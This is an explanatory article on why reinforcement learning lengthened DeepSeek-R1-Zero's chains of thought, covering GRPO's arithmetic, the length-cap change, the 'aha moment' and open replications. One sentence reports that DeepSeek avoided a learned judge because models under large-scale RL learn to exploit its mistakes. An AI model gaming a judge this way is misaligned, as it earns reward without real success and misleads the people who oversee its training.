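# DeepSeek-R1 and its open replications: why reinforcement learning lengthens chains of thought, and what that shows

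## DeepSeek's training run and its rising response length

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers a question. On competition mathematics it scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this way of answering a few months earlier. DeepSeek reported that its researchers rewarded correct answers and very little else, and that as training went on, the model solved a larger share of problems and wrote more text for each one.

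Researchers disagree about what that pairing means. On one reading, the training taught the model to reason better, and better reasoning takes more text. On the other, it mainly taught the model to reason for longer, and most of the added accuracy comes from using more computation on each answer. Both can be partly true. The two effects can be separated by holding the length of the answers fixed and measuring how much of the gain remains.

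### What DeepSeek trained, and how

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Response length is the number of tokens in a response, usually averaged over a batch of training questions. Each token takes a similar amount of computation, so response length is also a fair measure of inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers rather than when it trains. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, a chain of thought lets the model build on intermediate results instead of producing the answer immediately.

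DeepSeek started from a base model, which is a model that has learned only to predict text. This one, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for any one token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes that text as web pages and e-books with a lot of mathematics and code, so it contained a lot of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek's researchers write that they did not include these on purpose. They also write that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and that the later training found and strengthened the good ones. Other researchers have since found self-reflection in base models before any such training.

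That later training was reinforcement learning (RL). The model samples answers to a question, a rule marks them, and the training algorithm makes the correct ones more likely. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* describes the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the rule compares the final answer with a known one, and for programming, it runs the code against tests. Nobody grades the reasoning that leads to the answer. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) contrasts this with the older practice of having a model follow reasoning examples that people have selected. DeepSeek also chose not to use a second neural network to judge the model's work on reasoning problems, because it had found that a model under large-scale RL learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

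DeepSeek produced two models in this way. R1-Zero is the base model plus RL, with no fine-tuning on worked examples first. Others now call this recipe R1-Zero-like training. To make R1, the model the public uses, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, then applied RL, then fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and finished with another round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains of thought in a more natural voice, and DeepSeek attributes the vividness of R1's reasoning mostly to this kind of engineering. On AIME 2024, the US school mathematics competition used as the main test in this work, R1 reaches 79.8% and R1-Zero 77.9%. The extra stages improved readability and general usefulness far more than mathematics, so R1-Zero is the cleaner case for studying how RL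 affects response length.

### One GRPO update

DeepSeek's RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each response against other responses to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and gives the settings for R1-Zero. One update works as follows.

1. The model writes 16 responses to each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
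2. Rules give each response an accuracy reward and a format reward, in equal weight. The format reward depends only on whether the reasoning stands between the markers that DeepSeek set aside for it.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than its group: A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
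5. Two brakes keep the adjustment small. Both appear in the quantity that the algorithm maximises, averaged over the 16 responses: min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A) − βD.

Here ρ is the probability of the response under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Once a good response has become more than 1+ε times as likely as before, clipping stops further increases in its probability from raising the objective. The term D grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself. Its weight β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over a long run.

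Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 have the right format. The format reward is then the same for everyone and drops out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. What remains is four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The four pushes up and the twelve pushes down cancel in total. With other success rates the balance shifts:

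| Correct responses out of 16 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Training therefore strongly reinforces the only successful response to a hard question. If all 16 responses succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

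The reward has no length term, so a correct answer scores 1 whether it takes 200 tokens or 20,000. But if long responses are correct more often than short ones, they receive positive advantages more often, and the updates will favour length.

Response length can still affect training in other ways. One is through the cap on the number of tokens in a response, since a response cut off before its final answer cannot be marked correct. The choice of algorithm may matter as well. GRPO simplifies an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which commonly applies a small penalty for drift at every token. Long responses accumulate more of these penalties, and DeepSeek's researchers suggest in the supplementary information that this may hold response length down. GRPO applies the drift penalty outside the reward. If they are right, using GRPO removed a restraint on length, though they present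 this as an argument, not as the result of an experiment on length. Critics later identified a length bias in GRPO itself, caused by the way it averages the training loss over tokens.

### The run

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 responses. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at once and split them across 16 successive updates. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. It used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek estimates cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

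Over the run, the model's pass@1 score on AIME 2024, the share of problems it solves in a single try, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to Guo and colleagues' September 2025 article in *Nature* and DeepSeek's revised report. The first version of the report, from January 2025, gave a rise from 15.6% to 71.0%. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) quote that figure in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, an early outside reading from the Alan Turing Institute. Both versions describe the same model. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the January curves stop at around step 8,000, while the *Nature* article covers all 10,400 steps. This remains an inference, because the *Nature* article doesn't mention the lower figure. Both versions give 86.7% for majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer counts.

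R1-Zero improved most on the hardest problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, it soon solved 90 to 95% of problems in the three easier grades and stayed there. In the hardest grade, it rose from about 55% to about 90%.

A separate plot shows the average number of tokens per response against training steps. In the January version, the curve starts at a few hundred tokens and climbs, with some jitter, to roughly 10,000 near step 8,000, with no clear sign of levelling off. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, a newsletter post from the time of the release, says that accuracy and length both looked as if they could have kept rising with more training. The post also suggests why the growth was so pronounced. A model that has already learned to follow instructions has a usual response length that RL must first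 undo, whereas a base model does not. This was a guess, but other groups could test it by starting from different models.

The accuracy and response-length plots, which readers usually see side by side, cover different questions. Accuracy was measured on AIME 2024, and length on the training questions, which included programming, science and logic problems as well as math. The plots don't show whether the responses that grew longer were the ones that became correct.

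### The change of length cap at step 8,200

In the main text, Guo and colleagues describe a steady increase in thinking time, "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". This is hard to reconcile with their methods section, where they report raising the length cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. They write that performance and response length both jumped substantially at that step "as a result".

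The most abrupt rise in response length came after the researchers changed the length cap. Responses had already grown from a few hundred tokens to thousands during the first 8,200 steps, under the original cap. But the last part of the curve, and some of the accuracy that goes with it, came from training with different settings.

A higher cap could produce such a jump in at least two ways, which bear differently on the dispute. The effect may have been mechanical. If some responses had been hitting the old limit before reaching an answer, doubling the limit would let them finish, immediately raising both the average length and the number of correct answers without changing how the model reasons. Or the model may have learned to write longer responses, since very long attempts could now earn a reward for the first time and training could begin to reinforce them. An immediate jump fits the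 mechanical account better, and further growth over the following steps would fit learning. The average length alone can't separate the two. At around 10,000 tokens, it was far below the old cap, so only the longest responses can have reached the limit, and DeepSeek has not published how many did. DeepSeek gives a limit of 32,768 tokens for its benchmark tests in general, but doesn't state whether the AIME curve during training used the same one. If it did, the model can't have gained accuracy on AIME simply by finishing answers that ran past the old limit.

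Still, the change of cap is the closest thing to an experiment in the run. The researchers altered one setting at a known moment, and response length and accuracy both changed afterward. This is better evidence that the cap affected them than the rest of the plot provides for any cause.

### The "aha moment" and the word counts

DeepSeek cited the content of the model's responses, as well as their length, as evidence of better reasoning. The best-known example is an intermediate version of R1-Zero's response to an algebra problem, which was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for *a* greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets the fourth-degree equation x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", returns to the original equation and starts squaring again. Guo and colleagues present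 this as an aha moment both for the model, which had learned to rethink, and for themselves.

The transcript is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The fourth-degree equation is correct and factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, where the first factor yields the answer. In the lines that DeepSeek printed, the model therefore abandoned sound work and repeated the same first steps rather than catching an algebraic mistake. The excerpt ends before any answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the second attempt got further. The transcript does show that the model had come to write this way, stopping, announcing a doubt and beginning again. Mercer and colleagues called for more research on whether the model was learning to answer better through self-reflection.

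DeepSeek later supported the anecdote with word counts. Three people drew up a list of reflective words ("wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check"), and DeepSeek tracked how often R1-Zero used them. By the end of training the count had risen 5- to 7-fold. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

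The rise in reflective words may partly reflect longer responses, because longer text contains more of every common word, and "but" and "however" are very common. DeepSeek's description doesn't make clear whether the count is per response or per fixed amount of text. If it is per response, reflective words increased by less than response length did, so they made up a shrinking share of what the model wrote. Length is a weaker explanation for the curve for "wait", because the model went from almost never using the word to using it often. But the spikes in "wait" begin after step 8,000, and the length cap doubled at step 8,200, which is right next to it at the plot's resolution. The two changes may be unrelated, since the model was already using "wait" occasionally thousands of steps earlier, under the old cap. Still, anyone who cites the surge as a spontaneous turning point in the model's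 development should also mention that the researchers changed the length cap at about the same time.

### What a single run can establish

In this run, length and accuracy rose together by a large amount, although the reward did not depend on length. The model learned to produce long chains of thought without being shown long worked examples or rewarded for verbosity. Rewarding answers that passed rule-based checks was enough, at least with this base model, algorithm and limit on response length.

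Accuracy and response length rose together during training, but this does not establish that either caused the other. Longer chains of thought may have produced the extra correct answers. The model may instead have learned better methods that happen to take more words, or training may have lengthened the responses for reasons unrelated to accuracy while the model improved separately. Anything else that changed steadily over the 10,400 steps would correlate with both curves just as well.

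DeepSeek's failed experiments show that longer responses do not by themselves make a model more accurate. Before R1-Zero, its researchers tried the same kind of training on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses also grew longer, but the models began to repeat themselves and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The role of length is also unclear in R1-0528, a later update of R1. According to a session write-up by the conference organiser AI Engineer, average reasoning length on AIME rose from about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens, while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70.0% to 87.5%. DeepSeek had also put more computation into training and improved its algorithms, so the write-up does not attribute the gain to length alone.

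Separating the causes requires a comparison run with the same base model, questions and number of steps, but one difference, such as a cap that stays at 32,768 tokens to the end or at a few thousand from the start. DeepSeek has published no such run for R1-Zero.

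## Open replications: where responses grew longer and where they did not

Other groups began repeating DeepSeek's experiment within days of the January 2025 release, working from the finished models and a report. DeepSeek had released neither the training data nor the training code, as Hugging Face pointed out when it launched its own reproduction project, *Open-R1*. The January report also left out the number of responses per question, the batch size and the length cap used in training. DeepSeek published these only in September. The report gave the GRPO formula for whole responses but did not explain how to spread the training loss over the tokens within each one, a detail that turned out to affect response length. Each group filled the gaps in its own way, so the replications differ in algorithm, base model and length cap.

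Three papers from March 2025 report enough detail to compare their results. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, each trained a 32-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher on AIME than DeepSeek's model trained from the same base. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models with the same recipe. The table compares some of the runs from these three papers with DeepSeek's runs on smaller models, described in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Numerical AIME scores are averages over 16 to 64 tries per problem.

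| Project | Base model | Algorithm | Length cap | Response length | AIME 2024, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | 32,768 | not published | 47.0 after |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | modified GRPO | 20,480 | rose, with stalls | near 0 → 50 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | PPO | not stated | rose, with swings | 48.1 after |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | not stated | rose, partly in jumps | 17.9 after |
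| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-32B | modified GRPO | 8,192 | rose | 4.5 → 27.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Mistral-Small-24B | modified GRPO | 8,192 | rose | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | modified GRPO | 8,192 | rose slowly | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | DeepSeek-Math-7B | modified GRPO | 8,192 | about 300 → over 1,200 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Mistral-7B | modified GRPO | 8,192 | rose, much of it gibberish | 0.0 → 0.2 |
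| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | modified GRPO | about 4,000 (model's limit) | flat | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| DeepSeek, early runs | unnamed 7B and 16B | not stated | not stated | rose, repetitive | no meaningful gain |

### DAPO

DAPO is a training algorithm and an open system for running it, from ByteDance Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's owner, and Tsinghua University. Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Their first attempt, with plain GRPO, reached only 30% on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 47%. Other groups were having similar trouble, and they suspected that the R1 report had omitted details that a large run needs. They then added one change after another:

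| Change, added to all those above it | AIME 2024, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 | – |
| Overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 | 2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
| Token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

*Overlong filtering* drops from the loss any response cut off at the length cap. Plain GRPO marks these responses as wrong even if the reasoning was sound but unfinished, which gives the model a misleading training signal.

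*Clip-Higher* loosens one of GRPO's two constraints on how much an update changes the model. With the usual setting of ε = 0.2, clipping takes effect once a token has become 1.2 times as likely as before. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Unusual continuations become more likely only slowly, and the model's responses to a question become nearly identical. Yu and colleagues raised the upper ε to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2.

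*Soft overlong punishment* replaces the sudden penalty at the length cap with a gradual one. DAPO scores a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as −1. It deducts nothing for length up to 16,384 tokens. Over the next 4,096 tokens, the deduction rises linearly from 0 to 1 at the cap of 20,480. A correct response therefore scores 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at the cap. Unlike R1-Zero's reward, DAPO's includes a length term, which penalizes only the longest responses and does not penalize ordinary growth from hundreds to thousands of tokens.

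*Token-level loss* changes how much each token counts. Plain GRPO averages the loss within each response, then across responses. The first step divides by the response's own number of tokens, which is called length normalisation and gives every response the same total weight. If two incorrect responses both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token gets a push of −0.00058 in the short response and only −0.000058 in the long one. If the long response keeps repeating a phrase, training barely discourages any single repetition. Yu and colleagues found that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that response length grew in what they call an unhealthy way under this averaging.

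Their fix adds up the loss over all tokens in the group and divides once by the total number of tokens. Each token then counts the same regardless of which response it is in, so good reasoning in a long response gets full credit. The change added only one point of accuracy, but it made training steadier and altered how response length changed during training. Some of the lengthening in a plain GRPO run can therefore come from how the loss is calculated. Dr. GRPO, another modified algorithm, also removes the division by each response's length.

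*Dynamic sampling* discards questions that the model always or never answers correctly, because they give GRPO no training signal. It then draws new questions until the batch is full of ones that do. This produced the largest single gain, eight points.

The two changes to the treatment of overlong responses account for nine of the 20 points in the rise from 30 to 50. The individual gains are less reliable than the total gain. Yu and colleagues tested the changes in only one order, so each gain depends on the changes already made. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Averaging over 32 tries reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the variation between training runs.

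Yu and colleagues monitor response length during training. They argue that longer responses give the model more room to explore, which allows more complex reasoning to appear and be reinforced. But they also report considerable periods in which length stagnated or fell. To judge whether a run was deteriorating, they typically looked at length together with accuracy on held-out problems. Reward on the training questions rose reliably in most experiments, but it was often only weakly related to held-out accuracy.

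### Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu and colleagues, at the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, used the older PPO algorithm, in which a second network estimates the reward a partly written response is likely to receive. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Reward and response length rose at every size, so the effect does not require GRPO.

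Two of their settings affect response length. One is PPO's discount factor. When it is below 1, the final reward counts for less at tokens further from the end of the response. At 0.999, for example, a reward of 1 for a correct answer counts as 0.37 at a token 1,000 tokens earlier and less than 0.01 at a token 5,000 tokens earlier. Hu and colleagues report that any value below 1 shortens responses and limits the final score, so they set it to 1.

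Hu and colleagues also removed the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. DeepSeek's researchers had suggested, without an experiment, that PPO's usual per-token version of this penalty limits response length. On the 7B model, Hu and colleagues tested the penalty in the reward, as is common in PPO, and in the loss, as in GRPO. Training with neither produced better length growth and higher scores. This fits DeepSeek's suggestion only in part, because the GRPO version also did worse than no penalty.

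Length and accuracy did not always rise together. The 32B model's response length fluctuated while its reward kept rising. In the 7B run, reward and length both began rising faster around step 680, and Hu and colleagues saw more pronounced reflection in the responses from then on. They also found that correct responses containing words such as "wait" or "however" were longer than the average response. Length alone could explain this, as it could DeepSeek's word counts.

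Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 responses, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Over about 1,200 steps, they used 9.8 million responses, nearly twice as many as in DeepSeek's 32B run.

### SimpleRL-Zoo

Zeng and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained six Qwen2.5 models and four others, each on about 8,000 school and competition problems whose difficulty matched the model's ability. Accuracy rose in all ten models, and responses grew longer in nine. They had removed length normalisation from GRPO, as DAPO does, so the bias it introduces cannot explain the longer responses.

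The exception is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.2% to 59.5%, a gain as large as any in the study, but the responses that ended on their own stayed about as long as before. The result was the same with PPO. Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations: the model can handle only about 4,000 tokens, and it was already so good at the training problems that longer responses would have helped little. With a higher limit or harder problems, its responses might have grown. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to stop when it should, which base models often fail to do.

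Problem difficulty also mattered for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on their easiest problems, its responses became shorter and it ended up less accurate than when they trained it on harder ones.

In some runs, responses grew longer without any benefit because training was breaking down. This happened to Mistral-7B on hard problems, which it almost never solved. It also happened to Llama-3.1-8B when a strict rule deducted a point for badly formatted answers, and to Mistral-Small-24B when each question had only one or four sampled responses. To detect such failures, Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses that hit the length cap and measured average length only over those that ended normally. For most models, fewer than 5% of responses hit the cap, so their growth was real. A high share of Mistral-7B's responses hit it, and its long responses were incoherent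 text in several languages.

They also used GPT-4o to label reasoning behaviours in the responses. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost none to about half of all responses. In Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, these behaviours were common from the start and changed little, even as responses lengthened. Counting reflective words, as DeepSeek had done, would have missed some of the changes. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, such words stayed rare while the labelled behaviours increased markedly.

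### DeepSeek's failed small models

In DeepSeek's early runs with 7B and 16B models, responses grew longer without a real gain on AIME, which its researchers attribute to the models' small size. The 32B, 230B and 671B models did improve, and in *DeepSeek-R1* the researchers advise others to use sufficiently large models.

Factors other than model size must also matter. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it was released before OpenAI's o1 and so could not have been trained on the output of reasoning models. Strong prior training in mathematics seems to make up for a model's small size.

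The choice of test may also explain some of the failure. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-Math-7B quadrupled its response length and improved from 11.3% to 29.2% across six benchmarks, but stayed below 1% on AIME. Judged by AIME alone, its longer responses would have seemed to achieve nothing. DeepSeek used AIME as its main benchmark for the early runs, but it also saw repetition, which a hard test does not explain.

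### TinyZero and Open-R1

Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley released TinyZero, which was among the first replications, in January 2025. They trained small Qwen models for about $30 of computing on two arithmetic tasks, one of which was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Pan reported that step-by-step reasoning emerged in models with 1.5 billion parameters or more. This finding concerns whether small models learn to search and check at all. Response length in a number puzzle is a poor guide to competition mathematics. Hugging Face's tutorial *Mini-R1* uses GRPO on the same game to try to recreate the "aha moment".

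Open-R1 offers very little evidence on lengthening because its 7B model learned to write long chains of thought by imitating R1's. The project planned first to copy DeepSeek's smaller distilled models, which learn by fine-tuning on R1's outputs, then to repeat R1-Zero's pure RL, and finally to run the whole multi-stage process. The project page, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), marks only the first step as complete, in May 2025. The resulting 7B model was trained on 350,000 of R1's reasoning samples and scores 52.7% on AIME 2024, about the same as DeepSeek's equivalent.

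Open-R1 includes code for GRPO, but its example recipes start from models that have already been fine-tuned. *Applying GRPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with LIMO* (2025), by Hugging Face staff member lewtun, describes one such experiment with a limit of 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from mathematics samples that average about 6,100 tokens, so the starting model already wrote long responses and had little room to lengthen them. Such a run cannot show whether RL turns short responses into long ones.

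### What the replications share

These projects rule out several simple explanations for the longer responses. Response length and accuracy rose together under both PPO and GRPO, with and without a drift penalty, and after researchers had removed length normalisation. An accident of DeepSeek's private code or data could not have produced the same pattern in so many projects.

The runs still differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one setting. Qwen2.5-32B reached 27.2% in SimpleRL-Zoo with a cap of 8,192 tokens and 50% in DAPO with a cap of 20,480, but the difference cannot be attributed to the cap alone because DAPO also used different problems and made several other changes to the algorithm.

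The projects are also not fully independent, because they share models and software. All three runs that reached about 50% on AIME used Qwen2.5-32B, and six of the ten models in SimpleRL-Zoo belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Zeng and colleagues warn that Qwen2.5 models saw a lot of synthetic text in their original training and could reflect on their work before any RL. Yu and colleagues, using the same 32B model, saw virtually no checking or reflection early in training. The two groups used different prompts and problems, and only Zeng's group labelled responses systematically, so the disagreement is unresolved. Both groups also built on verl, open training software whose version of GRPO left out length normalisation by default. Open-Reasoner-Zero used a different code base but also trained Qwen2.5 models.

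For model families other than Qwen, the evidence comes mainly from R1-Zero and four of the models in SimpleRL-Zoo. Responses from three of those four grew longer and stayed coherent, but only Mistral-Small-24B made real progress on AIME.

All of this work also relies on problems with checkable answers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that on open-ended tasks, where another model has to judge the response, models trained this way often do little or no real reasoning before answering. Adding a length penalty made responses grow more steadily, and raising the length cap gradually avoided sudden spikes. This is further evidence that the cap affects how length grows, as it appears to have done when DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's cap in a single step.

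## Experiments on why responses lengthen and whether length helps

DeepSeek's run and its replications differ in too many settings for a comparison between them to isolate a cause. Other researchers have run smaller experiments in which they change only one or two settings. Some alter the training algorithm, some examine the base model before any RL, and some reward or penalise length directly.

### The length bias in GRPO

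In March 2025 a group in Singapore argued that part of the lengthening is a by-product of the training formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced it to length normalisation, which DAPO also removes. Take again the question with 4 correct responses out of 16, where each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token the following push:

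| Response | Advantage | Push per token at 1,000 tokens | Push per token at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.00173 | +0.00043 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00058 | −0.00014 |

Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as each token of the short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. It reinforces each token of a short correct answer more strongly than each token of a long one, so correct answers tend to get shorter.

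Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead, such as the length cap. It also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. In the example, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25, and every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty regardless of the answer's length.

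One experiment compared plain GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset. Under plain GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, its wrong answers were much shorter and it was about as accurate. But responses still lengthened as reward rose under Dr. GRPO, so the bias it removes explains only some of the growth.

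The bias seems to matter more for Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model that is weak at mathematics. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, but under Dr. GRPO, length rose much less. Liu and colleagues warn that a researcher who saw only the GRPO run could wrongly conclude that long reasoning had emerged. The model's accuracy improved mainly when it was trained on more mathematical text before RL. With Dr. GRPO, the original model's average across the five benchmarks rose from 3.3% to only 6.8%, while a version with two rounds of extra mathematical pretraining reached 20.7%.

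Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, these comparisons don't show how much of the effect comes from length normalisation alone, but later work supports the explanation. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with length normalisation and found that its wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones. A model that had already learned long reasoning from R1 trained stably with the same formula. They attribute the difference to how much response lengths vary within a single question. Dividing the loss by length has a larger effect when lengths vary more, and their standard deviation was 1.10 times the mean for the base model but 0.45 times for the other.

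The bias also weakens the evidence from one replication, Open-Reasoner-Zero. It used PPO, whose objective has no length normalisation, but Liu and colleagues found length normalisation in its code and in four other open PPO implementations. Its longer responses therefore cannot show that responses lengthen without the bias. The evidence for that comes from DAPO, SimpleRL-Zoo and the Dr. GRPO runs.

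### When removing the bias makes responses longer

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan accept that the bias exists but consider it minor in GRPO, because the pushes from correct and wrong answers roughly balance within each update, as in the example above.

They find a larger effect in a newer algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which computes one probability ratio per response and clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. With the looser upper limit that DAPO introduced, clipping discards more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and responses shrink because dividing by length favours short correct answers. When they trained a vision-language model with both algorithms, changing only the loss function, its responses grew longer under GRPO and collapsed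 in length under GSPO.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division:

| Model | Response length, GSPO → LUSPO | Average accuracy, GSPO → LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 → 3,940 tokens | 37.3% → 41.3% (four benchmarks) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 → 11,014 tokens | 68.0% → 80.0% (AIME 2024 and 2025) |

Removing essentially the same division shortened responses in one algorithm, where accuracy stayed about the same, and lengthened them in another, where accuracy rose. Liu, Yin and colleagues believe the longer responses caused the improvement, and they may be right. But LUSPO also changes which responses the model learns from most, and that could raise accuracy by itself.

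The training questions also affect response length. Under GSPO, the vision-language model's responses became much shorter when it trained on a set of image questions, but grew longer when the researchers added DAPO's mathematics problems, which need more complex reasoning. The loss function was the same both times. This supports the more favourable explanation of lengthening, that responses get longer when the problems require it.

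The way a run divides its data into updates can determine whether responses grow. Nohara and colleagues followed DAPO's default of sampling responses to 512 questions and then updating the model 16 times, on 32 questions each time. Response length and accuracy both fell. When they sampled and updated on the same 64 questions, length rose throughout and accuracy remained stable. They suspect the decline came from small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, because these differences grow over many updates from one batch. R1-Zero's training also used 16 updates per batch, but its responses grew, so this setting doesn't always shorten them.

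### Does the bias explain R1-Zero?

It is unclear whether R1-Zero's training had this bias. The version of GRPO that DeepSeek published in 2024 divides by response length, but the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole response without dividing by length. Read literally, that formula gives every token the full advantage however long the response is.

The code probably didn't apply the clipping limit to whole responses. If each token in a 10,000-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 22,000 times more likely, which would far exceed any ordinary limit. DeepSeek's researchers also warn that a low limit cuts off the training signal for many tokens, which suggests that their code clips token by token. How it then combines the tokens is unknown.

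R1-Zero's own responses offer some indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 MATH questions and measured the average length of their responses as text, which appears to mean characters and not tokens:

| Responses | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If the length bias had driven most of the growth, wrong answers should have lengthened much more than correct ones, but both grew by almost the same factor. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solves many questions that the base model got wrong, and these harder questions tend to need longer answers, which raises the average length of correct answers. The figures also leave out responses that were cut off. Still, it is hard to attribute an eightfold increase in the length of correct answers to a bias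 that favours short ones.

DeepSeek suggested that PPO's per-token drift penalty holds response length down. If this penalty averages 0.0001 per token, a 1,000-token response loses 0.1, while a 10,000-token response loses 1, the entire reward for a correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on accuracy but not on length. Open-Reasoner-Zero's experiments only partly supported the idea.

### Self-reflection before RL

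The algorithm can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally. DeepSeek presented the "aha moment" as emerging during RL. To test this, Liu and colleagues sampled responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. They counted a response as self-reflective if it contained a phrase such as "recheck" or "think again" and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also classified it as reflecting on its work. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives.

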